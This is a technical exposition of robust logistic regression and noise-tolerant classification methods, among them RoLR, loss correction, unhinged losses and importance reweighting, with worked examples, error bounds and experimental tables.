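Training minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty c·Σ|sᵢ|, which keeps most shifts at exactly zero. If a positive example has a negative label, a large negative shift can explain the label without moving the weights. The program discards the shifts after training. Each shift is equivalent to the weight on an extra feature that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, so the problem stays convex and standard software can solve it.

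For fixed weights, the penalty makes the best shift zero if σ(−m) is at most c. If σ(−m) is larger, the best shift reduces the example's pull to exactly c. With c = 0.1, a flipped label at a score of −4 has a pull of 0.1 instead of 0.98, while a correct label at a score of 4 still has a pull of 0.018. About six such correct examples now balance the flipped one, rather than 55.

An extreme input can still have an unlimited effect, because the method multiplies the capped strength by the input. The method also fails on a version of Long and Servedio's four examples, because the loss that remains once the shifts take their best values is still a convex potential.

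Tibshirani and Manning tested the method on a simplified version of named-entity recognition, deciding whether each word is part of a person's name. The training set had about 224,000 words from Wikipedia and 393,633 features, with labels from a single crowd worker of average reliability. The test set was carefully labelled news text. The shift model reached an F1 score of 83.22, against 81.19 for ordinary logistic regression. Nearly all the gain came from finding more of the names (90.5% instead of 85.9%).

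The flip model scored 81.17. It estimated both flip rates as zero, which makes it equivalent to ordinary logistic regression. Tibshirani suggests that with more features than examples, the model can fit a wrong label by adjusting one of its many weights instead of using the flip rates. Changing the starting values or strengthening the penalty on the weights didn't help.

The longer 2013 report also includes a simple filter that discards any example whose label differs from that of one of its nearest neighbours, then runs ordinary logistic regression on the rest. The table gives accuracy in four simulations and F1 for the Wikipedia task.

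| Test | Ordinary | Filter | Flip model | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of negatives flipped at random, uniform features | 79.6 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 81.1 |
| The same with bell-curve features | 79.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| All negatives in one small region flipped | 87.1 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| Random flips, data not quite logistic | 86.0 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| Names in Wikipedia text (F1) | 81.2 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 83.2 |

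No method is best in every setting. The flip model recovers the correct flip rates and beats the shifts by six points when labels are flipped at random in the way it assumes. The shifts do better when the logistic model is slightly wrong or there are very many features. But on the Wikipedia task they beat the filter by only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement there doesn't require shifts.

The gain was also smaller with labels from a rule-based program that had missed about 37% of the names. The F1 score rose from 77.12 to 78.06, but only after Tibshirani used the known error rate to choose the penalty. Such a program tends to mislabel the same word every time, and all of these methods have trouble detecting clustered errors.

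### RoLR: capping inputs and trimming the sum

Neither of these models is guaranteed to withstand extreme inputs. An older proposal by Daryl Pregibon modifies the loss so that, above a cutoff, it grows only as the square root of the original loss. At fixed weights, this reduces the pull of an extreme input, but the pull still grows without limit as the input grows.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*, designed an algorithm called RoLR for training sets that contain arbitrary outliers. They assume n good examples and at most n₁ outliers, whose inputs and labels can be anything, and write λ = n₁/n. Only the direction of the weights matters for classification, so they take the true weight vector w* to have length 1. With p features, RoLR works as follows:

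1. Discard every example whose input has length T or more, where T = 4√((log p + log n)/n). This formula assumes that the features have a variance of order 1/n.
2. For a candidate w of length at most 1, compute the product yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ for each remaining example, and add up the n smallest products.
3. Return the w for which this trimmed sum is largest.

The trimmed sum is concave in w, so a computer can find its maximum efficiently. Feng and colleagues rewrite the problem as a linear program with one extra constraint on the length of w.

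Step 2 removes the largest products, which belong to the examples that agree most strongly with w. If an attacker adds an outlier to support a wrong w, the outlier's product at that w is among the largest, so RoLR leaves it out of the sum. An outlier can still lower the score of the true weights, but it can do little to raise the score of a wrong w.

Without outliers or trimming, the best w points in the direction of Σ yᵢxᵢ. When the classes are balanced, this gives the rule based on the difference between class averages, which van Rooyen and colleagues obtained with a strong penalty on the weights.

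### Why RoLR also covers flipped labels

Feng and colleagues wrote mainly about corrupted inputs, but their objective depends on each example only through y·x. Flipping the label changes y·x to −y·x, and so does keeping the label and replacing x with −x. A flipped label is therefore a special case of an input outlier, so any guarantee against arbitrary outliers also covers flipped labels.

Neither the discarding nor the trimming removes most flipped examples. Flipping a label doesn't change the input, so it doesn't affect whether the example passes the length test. The product at the true weights is usually negative for a flipped example, so the example stays among the n smallest.

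Its influence is still bounded. Because w has length at most 1 and every remaining input is shorter than T, each product lies between −T and T. Flipping one label therefore changes the trimmed sum by less than 2T for every w, and flipping k labels changes it by less than 2kT. Ordinary logistic regression has no such limit, because the inputs can be arbitrarily long.

### The error bound and the 36% figure

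Feng and colleagues give a bound on the distance between RoLR's answer ŵ and the true weights. For labels that follow the logistic model without extra noise, features with unit variance, and many more examples than features, it simplifies to

**‖ŵ − w*‖ ≲ 3.54λ**

If there is one outlier for every ten good examples (λ = 0.1), the error is at most 0.354, which is an angle of about 20 degrees. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the bound is informative only when 3.54λ is below 2, or λ is below 0.56. At that limit, outliers make up 0.56/1.56 of the sample, which is the claimed tolerance of 36%.

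This definition of tolerance is lenient. An error of √2 means that ŵ is at right angles to w*, so for evenly spread inputs its predictions are no better than chance. The bound rules this out only when λ is below 0.40, which corresponds to 29% of the sample.

The scaling also seems to be wrong. The simplified bound has no term for the threshold T, because T shrinks to zero as n grows if the features have a variance of order 1/n, as assumed. But the bound uses the average product of a good example for features with a variance of about 1. If the variance is 1 throughout, T becomes 4√(log p + log n), which grows with n.

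With 20 features and 1,000 good examples, the threshold is 12.6, and a good example has an average product of about 0.41 at the true weights w*. If 100 outliers of length 12 point in the direction of w* and have the label −1, they contribute −1,200 to the trimmed sum at w*, while the good examples contribute at most about 410. The total is negative, so w* scores worse than the zero vector. For large samples of this kind, RoLR returns the zero vector, which has an error of 1, although 3.54λ is 0.354.

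The tolerance of 36% therefore doesn't appear to hold for the published algorithm. The limit of 2T per flipped label still holds. Flips on ordinary inputs do much less damage than these outliers because a typical product is far smaller than T.

### Assumptions, objections and simulations

The theorem requires sub-Gaussian inputs, meaning extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. The proof also requires the average of y·x to point in the direction of w*. This is true for independent bell-curve features with equal variance but can fail when features are correlated.

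A threshold on length can discard good data when there are many features. Good inputs with p unit-variance features have a typical length of √p. With 300 features and 1,000 examples, the typical length is 17.3 and the threshold is 14.2, so RoLR would discard nearly all the good data.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*, two of the three reviewers objected that the user has to know the number of outliers in advance. Feng and colleagues replied that an upper bound is enough, and that half the sample size would work. With a loose bound, however, the algorithm trims many good examples. One reviewer also thought the error bounds were probably too loose for quantitative use, and pointed out that the simulations favoured the method because the outliers were much more spread out than the good inputs.

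Those simulations used 1,000 good examples with 20 unit-variance features. Each outlier had entries drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 and the label that the reversed weights −w* would give it. Ordinary logistic regression had an error of around 1.3 once λ reached 0.3, worse than returning the zero vector. RoLR's error was about 0.5 even at λ = 0.8, where outliers make up roughly 45% of the sample. In the classification version, RoLR misclassified about 40% of test examples as λ approached 1, while ordinary logistic regression misclassified up to 80%.

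It is hard to tell which step produced the improvement. The outliers have a typical length of about 26, so a threshold of 12.6 would have removed nearly all of them and left ordinary logistic regression with clean data. But when Feng and colleagues gave ordinary logistic regression the same preprocessing, its error still rose above 1 at λ = 0.5, so their code must have used a looser threshold than the formula gives for these inputs.

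RoLR is also less accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the data has no outliers, because it maximises a simple correlation rather than the likelihood. Its error in that case was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression.

### Later guarantees

*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that fits the model, sets aside the examples whose labels are least probable under the current weights, refits on the rest, and repeats until the likelihood stops improving. Unlike RoLR, this method removes the flipped labels far from the boundary.

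Suppose an adversary inspects the whole sample and then changes a fraction ε of the labels. For logistic regression with sub-Gaussian inputs, Awasthi and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is at most of order ε·log(1/ε). No method can do better than order ε. Their proof requires ε to be below a small, unspecified constant, so there is no figure to compare with 36%. If the adversary can also change inputs, filtering the data first preserves the result, if the covariance of the good inputs is known.

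Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, keep the same loss but replace the average gradient at each step of gradient descent with an estimate that a minority of outliers can't move far. This also handles corrupted inputs and needs weaker assumptions about the uncorrupted ones, but the error is of order √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted examples. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption gives an error of 0.1, compared with about 0.05 if the error were of order ε·log(1/ε).

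Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, also obtain an error of order √ε, with an algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. Their theorem covers many response curves, including the logistic one, but it assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Yes-or-no labels don't exactly satisfy the assumption about noise.

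For some methods, the only evidence that they work for classification is experimental. Mukhoty, Dey and Kar (2022), in *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models*, weight each example by how probable its label is under the current model. They keep the weights nearly equal at first, so that a bad starting point does less harm, and then gradually make them more selective. On simulated data with flipped labels, their method's error was about a tenth that of the other robust methods they tried.

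Their proofs also cover other problems, such as fitting a line to numerical labels by least squares. For that problem, the method tolerates 18% corrupted labels if the adversary must choose which labels to corrupt without seeing the data, but the proven tolerance falls to 0.36% if the adversary sees the data first.

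## Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Bootkrajang and Kabán build the flip rates into one model. If the rates are already known, we can instead change the loss, an approach that works with many losses and models. Natarajan and colleagues give two ways to do this under class-conditional noise. The first replaces the loss with a corrected version that equals the clean loss on average. The second keeps the loss but weights positive and negative labels differently.

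### A loss that is right on average

Write ℓ(t, y) for the loss when the score is t and the label is y. We want a corrected loss ℓ̃ that takes the observed label but has the same expected value as ℓ with the clean label. A true positive keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ₊₁, and a true negative with probability 1 − ρ₋₁, so ℓ̃ must satisfy two equations:

(1 − ρ₊₁)·ℓ̃(t,+1) + ρ₊₁·ℓ̃(t,−1) = ℓ(t,+1)

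(1 − ρ₋₁)·ℓ̃(t,−1) + ρ₋₁·ℓ̃(t,+1) = ℓ(t,−1)

The solution is

**ℓ̃(t,+1) = [(1 − ρ₋₁)·ℓ(t,+1) − ρ₊₁·ℓ(t,−1)] / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)**

**ℓ̃(t,−1) = [(1 − ρ₊₁)·ℓ(t,−1) − ρ₋₁·ℓ(t,+1)] / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)**

Take the logistic loss at a score of 2, with ρ₊₁ = 0.3 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1:

| Observed label | Logistic loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.127 | −0.873 |
| −1 | 2.127 | 2.460 |

If the example is truly positive, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.873) + 0.3 × 2.460 = 0.127. If it is truly negative, the average is 0.9 × 2.460 + 0.1 × (−0.873) = 2.127. Both averages match the clean loss, and the correction doesn't require knowing which labels flipped.

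With enough data, minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels is therefore equivalent to minimising the original loss on clean labels, for any family of classifiers. This equivalence applies to Long and Servedio's four examples, where minimising the ordinary logistic loss works with clean labels but fails with noisy ones.

### Negative values and lost convexity

The corrected loss can be negative, as in the first row of the table. For the logistic loss, ℓ(t,−1) is always larger than ℓ(t,+1) by exactly t, so the formulas simplify:

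ℓ̃(t,+1) = ℓ(t,+1) − t·ρ₊₁/(1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)

ℓ̃(t,−1) = ℓ(t,−1) + t·ρ₋₁/(1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)

The correction adds a term that is linear in the score. At the flip rates above, each increase of 1 in an already high score on an observed positive lowers its loss by about 0.5, so the loss has no lower bound. Over the whole distribution this does no harm because the larger losses on flipped examples offset it. But on a finite training set, a model that can match every observed label can make all its scores more extreme and drive the average loss towards minus infinity. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the many-class version out of its main analysis because that version's negative weights make training prone to collapse.

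Adding a straight line doesn't affect convexity. More generally, Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss is convex if the original is convex and has the same curvature for both labels at every score. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss doesn't. At the same flip rates, the corrected hinge loss for an observed positive is 4.5 at a score of −2, 3 at −1 and 1 at 0. A convex function with the same values at −2 and 0 would be at most 2.75 at −1, so the corrected hinge loss isn't convex.

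Natarajan and colleagues suggest a way to minimise the average corrected hinge loss, even though it may not be convex. With enough data, this average is close to the clean hinge risk, which is convex, so the learner can minimise the largest convex function that lies below the average and still get a nearly optimal classifier. They concede that this function is hard to compute in general. A learner that updates its weights after each example does not need to compute it, because its guarantee requires only the expected loss to be convex.

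### The cost in variance

Subtracting one corrected loss from the other gives

ℓ̃(t,+1) − ℓ̃(t,−1) = [ℓ(t,+1) − ℓ(t,−1)] / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)

The correction widens the gap between the losses for the two labels, from 2 to 3.33 in the example. A point with a score of 2 whose true label is positive has a clean loss of 0.127. Its corrected loss is −0.873 if the label is unflipped and 2.460 if it is flipped, with a standard deviation of 1.53. This variation averages out only over many points.

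In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the noise multiplies the term for the richness of the family by

(1 + |ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁|) / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)

This factor is about 1.25 at Cormack and Kołcz's spam rates and 2 in the example. The term typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so to compensate the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples in the first case and 4 times as many in the second. Under symmetric noise the factor is 1/(1 − 2ρ), as in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

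*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb for symmetric noise, where n noisy labels are about as useful as n(1 − 2ρ)² clean ones. The rule overestimates the usefulness of noisy labels for inputs whose class is nearly certain, because the clean loss hardly varies there. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also divides by 1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁ to correct noisy rewards in language-model training.

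### Different costs for the two labels

The second method only moves the threshold. It multiplies the loss by 1 − α for examples labelled +1 and by α for those labelled −1. Suppose an input has a noisy posterior of q. Under the weighted 0-1 loss, predicting −1 costs (1 − α)q on average and predicting +1 costs α(1 − q), so predicting +1 is cheaper when q > α. The right α is therefore the noisy posterior of an input with even odds:

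**α = (1 − ρ₊₁ + ρ₋₁) / 2**

With ρ₊₁ = 0.3 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1, α is 0.4, so a positive label counts 1.5 times as much as a negative one. The extra weight compensates for true positives being flipped more often than true negatives. With this α, the weighted noisy risk under the 0-1 loss equals the clean risk times (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)/2, plus a constant. It therefore ranks all classifiers in the same order as the clean risk, even within a family that doesn't contain the Bayes classifier.

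*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to other thresholds. To predict +1 only when the clean posterior exceeds δ, the learner sets α = ρ₋₁ + (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)·δ. With the spam example's flip rates, a filter that should block only messages with at least a 90% chance of being spam would use α = 0.873.

The weighted loss stays convex and never becomes negative. For the usual threshold of 1/2, it also requires only the difference between the flip rates. Assuming the rates are 0.2 and 0 when they are actually 0.3 and 0.1 still gives α = 0.4.

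If the two flip rates are equal, α is 1/2 and the method changes nothing. Liu and Tao object that label-dependent costs therefore can't improve results under symmetric noise, and that the theory excludes losses that aren't classification-calibrated. The first objection matters little for a flexible model, since symmetric noise leaves its threshold in the right place, but it matters a lot for a linear one. With the recommended α, weighted logistic regression is the same as ordinary logistic regression, and it misclassifies two of Long and Servedio's four examples.

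Natarajan and colleagues call weighted logistic regression "provably noise-tolerant", but their guarantee for surrogate losses includes a term for how far the best classifier in the family falls short of the best possible one. That term can be large for linear classifiers.

### What the experiments tested

The best-known result in the 2013 paper is an accuracy of over 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted. It comes from "banana", a two-dimensional dataset with overlapping classes. A support vector machine with label-dependent costs scored 90.8% with clean labels, 90.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. Because the noise was symmetric, the recommended costs were equal and the method was an ordinary support vector machine. The result is good evidence that a flexible classifier can withstand symmetric noise, but it doesn't test either correction.

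With both flip rates at 0.4, the submitted version of the paper by Natarajan and colleagues described the noise level as 80%, the sum of the two rates. A reviewer pointed out that only 40% of labels flip in that case.

The corrected logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy on artificial data with separable classes and 40% symmetric noise. On six standard benchmark datasets with three noise settings each, it was best or tied for best in 9 of 18 comparisons with label-dependent costs and three earlier noise-tolerant methods.

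The 2013 benchmarks had no uncorrected baseline. The 2018 paper adds one, along with a seventh dataset, and the correction looks much less effective. For linear support vector machines, tuned label-dependent costs gave exactly the same accuracy as equal costs in 18 of 21 comparisons, including all seven with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, where the costs should in theory be unequal. The likely reason is that Natarajan and colleagues chose the costs by cross-validation on noisy labels. A classifier trained without correction agrees best with noisy labels, so this procedure tends to select equal costs.

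The corrected logistic loss had higher accuracy than ordinary logistic regression in 16 of the 21 comparisons, but lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) in 16 of the 21. Much of its advantage in accuracy seems to come from predicting the larger class more often. On the breast cancer data, where 70.7% of examples are negative, its accuracy was between 67.8% and 70.1%, slightly worse than always predicting negative.

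Natarajan and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed flip rates are wrong by 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy fell as the error grew, but mostly stayed close to its value with the correct rates. The true flip rates were equal across classes in every test, so the results don't cover unequal noise.

All of these experiments added artificial flips that fit the noise model. When another reviewer asked whether constant flip rates within each class were realistic, Natarajan and colleagues replied that they were not claiming real data behaved this way.

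### Losses that need no flip rates

For some losses, the correction for symmetric noise makes no difference to the answer, so the learner doesn't need to know the flip rate. These are the symmetric losses, which satisfy

**ℓ(t,+1) + ℓ(t,−1) = C**

for some constant C at every score t. Substituting this into the corrected loss with both flip rates equal to ρ gives

ℓ̃(t, y) = ℓ(t, y)/(1 − 2ρ) − Cρ/(1 − 2ρ)

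This is the original loss rescaled and shifted, so both have the same minimiser in every family of classifiers. The 0-1 loss and its smooth version, the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m), are both symmetric, but neither is convex.

van Rooyen and colleagues found a convex one by removing the corner from the hinge loss. Their "unhinged" loss is

**ℓ(t, y) = 1 − y·t**

The loss values for the two labels always add up to 2. At a score of 10, for example, the loss is 11 for a negative label and −9 for a positive label.

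The unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to rescaling and shifts. If ℓ(t,+1) is convex, then ℓ(t,−1) = C − ℓ(t,+1) is concave, so ℓ(t,−1) can also be convex only if it is a straight line.

Symmetry isn't always necessary for noise tolerance, since the squared loss isn't symmetric but tolerates symmetric noise with linear classifiers. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that symmetry is necessary under the stronger requirement that the clean and noisy risks rank all classifiers in the same order, including those that assign scores at random.

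Because the unhinged loss has no minimum, the learner must limit the length of the weight vector. The best linear weights then point along the average of y·x, which takes one pass through the data to compute. The strength of the limit changes only the size of the scores, so it needs no tuning. A support vector machine gives exactly the same weights if its penalty is at least the square of the longest input's length, because no margin then exceeds 1, the point where the hinge loss reaches zero.

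With unequal flip rates, the average becomes

E[Ŷ·X] = (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)·E[Y·X] + (ρ₋₁ − ρ₊₁)·E[X]

The last term pulls the weights towards or away from the average input. Subtracting the average input from every example beforehand removes this term, but the learner still has to find the right threshold.

Choosing a threshold to maximise balanced accuracy does not require the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues show that the best threshold on the noisy posterior is the fraction of examples with positive labels. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), minimising the balanced error under any symmetric loss gives the same classifier on clean and noisy labels. In experiments, symmetric losses could do significantly better than others at this task.

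### What symmetry gives up

The unhinged loss rewards a larger margin on an example that is already correct as much as it rewards fixing a mistake. Long and Servedio exploit this in their separable dataset, where all the labels are positive and there is no noise:

- a quarter of the examples are at (1, 0);
- a quarter are at (γ, √(1 − γ²));
- half are at (γ, −2γ).

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. With γ = 0.05, the unhinged weights point along (0.288, 0.200). The second group pulls them upwards even though it is already on the correct side, and the third group gets a score of about −0.006, so half the predictions are wrong. Boosting with this loss wouldn't help, because it could keep choosing the same base classifier in every round.

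Experiments by van Rooyen and colleagues show both the benefit and the drawback of the unhinged loss. On a version of Long and Servedio's four-point example with 40% symmetric noise, it made no errors, while the hinge loss had an average error of 42%. But on one of their real datasets with clean labels, the unhinged loss had an error of 19%, against 5% for the hinge loss. The hinge loss still had the lower error at 10% noise and fell behind only at 20%, when its error reached 21%.

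Bounded symmetric losses have a different weakness, which is that they limit the influence of examples that strongly contradict the model, including correctly labelled ones that it hasn't learned yet. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) compares the two types on photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Its bounded loss is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded class. With two classes, this is the sigmoid loss.

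They obtain a many-class unhinged loss by taking the cross-entropy loss (the many-class form of the logistic loss) and subtracting its average over all possible labels. They also test α-MAE, which combines the unhinged loss and MAE. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | MAE | Unhinged | α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 93.5 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
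| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 69.7 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 75.4 | 58.7 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 77.3 | 16.7 | 74.7 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 47.8 | 7.3 | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 45.5 | 5.6 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

MAE fails on CIFAR-100 even without added noise. The unhinged loss trails cross-entropy by less than three points there and beats it by 12 under symmetric noise, but does slightly worse under class-dependent noise, which its theory doesn't cover in general. This last result depends heavily on the training schedule. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for the first 95% of training, the unhinged loss scored 64.8% under the same class-dependent noise, against 49.1% for cross-entropy.

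## Importance reweighting: the Liu and Tao method

With label-dependent costs, all positive labels have the same weight, however implausible some of them are. Liu and Tao give each training example its own weight, which depends on both the input and the recorded label. They borrow the idea from domain adaptation, where a program trains on one distribution but has to perform well on another. Examples that are more common in the second distribution than in the first get more weight. Here, the first distribution produces inputs with recorded labels, and the second produces the same inputs with clean labels.

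### Deriving the weights

Write p(x, y) for the probability of an input x with the clean label y, and p̃(x, y) for the probability of x with the observed label y. The clean risk of a classifier f is its average loss over p. Multiplying and dividing each term by p̃ turns this into an average over the noisy distribution:

R(f) = Σ p(x, y)·ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p̃(x, y)·[p(x, y) / p̃(x, y)]·ℓ(f(x), y)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight β. Label noise changes the labels but not the inputs, so both probabilities contain the same factor P(x). It cancels, which leaves the clean posterior of the recorded label divided by its noisy posterior:

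β(x, ŷ) = P(Y=ŷ|x) / P(Ŷ=ŷ|x)

The learner therefore doesn't need to model the distribution of the inputs, which would be very hard for images or text. It still doesn't know the clean posterior, but under class-conditional noise it can calculate this from the noisy posterior and the flip rates. Write P(ŷ|x) for the noisy posterior of the recorded label, and ρ_opp for the flip rate of the opposite class (ρ₋₁ for a positive label, ρ₊₁ for a negative one). Then

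**β(x, ŷ) = (P(ŷ|x) − ρ_opp) / ((1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)·P(ŷ|x))**

Training minimises the average of β(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)·ℓ(f(xᵢ), ŷᵢ) over the noisy training set.

### Worked weights

Take ρ₊₁ = 0.3 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1 again, and an input with a noisy posterior P(Ŷ=+1|x) of 0.55. The two possible weights are

- (0.55 − 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.55) = 1.364 for a positive label;
- (0.45 − 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.45) = 0.556 for a negative label.

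Among 100 examples with this input, about 55 are labeled positive and 45 negative. After weighting, they count as 75 and 25, which matches the clean posterior of 0.75. The table lists the weights for other inputs.

| Noisy posterior | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean posterior** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Weight of a positive label** | 0 | 0.909 | 1.25 | 1.364 | 1.406 | 1.429 |
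| **Weight of a negative label** | 1.111 | 1.026 | 0.833 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0 |

In the first column the input is certainly negative, so a positive label must be wrong and gets a weight of 0. In the last column the input is certainly positive, so a negative label gets a weight of 0. At every input the weights average to 1 over the observed labels, so reweighting changes the balance between the two labels but not the input's total influence.

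If the classes don't overlap, every input belongs in the first or last column. Reweighting then removes all the wrongly labelled examples and scales up the rest to compensate.

Reweighting also fixes the failure in Long and Servedio's four-point example, which label-dependent costs leave unchanged. With 10% symmetric noise and only positive clean labels, each positive label gets a weight of 1.11 and each negative label gets 0. The weighted data then match the clean data, on which minimizing the logistic loss gives a perfect classifier. However, these weights require a noisy posterior of 0.9 at every point, and linear logistic regression would estimate it as about 0.47 at the two penalizers, so estimating the posterior requires a more flexible model than the final classifier.

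### Why any surrogate loss will do

The weights are never negative because, under class-conditional noise, P(ŷ|x) equals ρ_opp plus a term that is zero or positive, so the numerator of β is at least zero. The weights are also fixed before training starts. A sum of convex losses with fixed non-negative weights is convex, so the reweighted hinge loss is still convex, whereas the corrected hinge loss of Natarajan and colleagues may not be. The weighted loss also can't decrease to minus infinity, as the corrected logistic loss can. Any training program that accepts example weights can use the method.

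The derivation assumes nothing about ℓ, so it covers every surrogate loss. Liu and Tao mention the Cauchy and Welsch losses, which are nonconvex and limit the effect of outliers, as well as losses that aren't classification-calibrated. But the method only recovers the clean risk for the chosen loss, so a loss that works badly on clean labels will still work badly. One of their examples is an exponential loss that is steeper for mistakes, equal to e^(−2m) for margins m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. Even with clean labels, the best score under this loss is 0 for every input with a clean posterior between 1/3 and 2/3, so the classifier makes no prediction for those inputs.

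The weights are guaranteed to be non-negative only if the noisy posterior and flip rates are correct. If the true noisy posterior is 0.1 but the estimate is 0.05, a positive label gets a weight of −1.67, and the weighted loss may no longer be convex or bounded below. One of Liu and Tao's two versions avoids this by using the lowest estimated posteriors in the training set as the flip rates. If the rates come from any other source, the program has to set negative weights to zero.

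Smaller errors in the estimated noisy posterior also matter, mostly for labels that are probably wrong. Estimating it as 0.12 instead of 0.10 raises the weight of a certainly wrong positive label from 0 to 0.28. At a noisy posterior of 0.55, the same error changes the weight by only 0.01.

### A second formula that doesn't hold

Liu and Tao also derive weights from the inverse rates, which are the fractions of observed labels that are wrong: π₊₁ = P(Y=−1|Ŷ=+1) and π₋₁ = P(Y=+1|Ŷ=−1). They calculate the clean posterior as

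P(Y=+1|x) = (1 − π₊₁ − π₋₁)·P(Ŷ=+1|x) + π₋₁

This equation assumes that, for a given recorded label, the chance of an error is the same at every input. Under class-conditional noise, that chance varies with the input. For example, a "spam" label is much more likely to be wrong on an email that is obviously legitimate than on one that is obviously spam.

With balanced classes and the flip rates above, π₊₁ is 0.125 and π₋₁ is 0.25. For an input that is certainly negative, the formula gives a clean posterior of 0.31 instead of 0, and a positive label gets a weight of 3.1 instead of 0. Liu and Tao report that this version performed poorly and suggest that the inverse rates were hard to estimate, but the formula itself is probably another reason. A learner that has the inverse rates can avoid the formula's error by using the proportions of observed labels to convert them to flip rates, then applying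 the first formula.

### The guarantees

Proposition 1 of Liu and Tao assumes that the learner knows the noisy posterior and the flip rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean risk and the weighted empirical risk then differ, for every classifier in the family at once, by at most

**[(1 − U) / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)]·ℜ + b·√(log(1/δ) / 2n)**

ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels and typically shrinks as 1/√n. The constant b is an upper limit on the weighted loss, and U is the smallest value of ρ_opp / P(ŷ|x). The factor in brackets is the largest possible weight, which is 1.43 in the example.

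The corresponding factor for the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues is 2 at these flip rates. The gap is much wider under 40% symmetric noise, where the factor is 1.67 for reweighting and 5 for the corrected loss. But the two factors aren't directly comparable, because the corrected loss requires only the flip rates, while Proposition 1 also assumes that the learner knows the noisy posterior at every training input. Estimating that posterior well takes a lot of data when the noise is heavy.

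By Theorem 1, any surrogate loss for ordinary classification also works under class-conditional noise if the learner has accurate estimates of the noisy posterior and flip rates. The excess risk then shrinks at the same rate as it would with clean labels.

Proposition 2 covers the case where the learner has to estimate the posterior but still knows the flip rates. Liu and Tao estimate the posterior through a ratio of two probability densities, and assume that their model can represent the true ratio. The squared error of this estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is now the number of observed positives or observed negatives, whichever is smaller. This slower term dominates the bound on the excess risk, and halving it takes 16 times as many examples, rather than 4 times as many. Since this is an upper bound, the method may do better in practice.

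Proposition 3 covers estimated flip rates. Its extra error term has the same n^(−1/4) rate but is divided by roughly (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)², which multiplies it by about 2.8 in the example and by 25 under 40% symmetric noise. The proof also has a gap. It treats a bound on the average squared error over all inputs as if it held at each input. The average bound isn't enough, because the estimated flip rates depend on the posterior at a few extreme inputs.

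### Accuracy on six datasets

Liu and Tao first tested the methods on artificial data with 1,000 points, two features and two separable classes. They gave every method the true flip rates and tried six noise settings. Reweighting outperformed label-dependent costs and the corrected loss, even though it also had to estimate the posterior. Separable classes suit reweighting because the ideal weight of every wrong label is zero.

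The main tests used six benchmark datasets of 215 to 2,086 examples. Liu and Tao randomly split each dataset ten times into 75% training and 25% test data, and flipped only the training labels. They used flip rates (ρ₊₁, ρ₋₁) of (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). In one version of reweighting, they estimated the flip rates from the noisy posterior, and in the other they chose them by cross-validation on the noisy training labels. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the 18 combinations of dataset and noise setting. "Kernel" classifiers can learn curved boundaries.

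| Method | Kernel, hinge | Kernel, logistic | Linear, hinge | Linear, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.04 | 71.75 | 75.03 | 75.05 |
| Label-dependent costs | 75.44 | 72.69 | 76.06 | 75.72 |
| Corrected loss | – | 73.00 | – | 76.07 |
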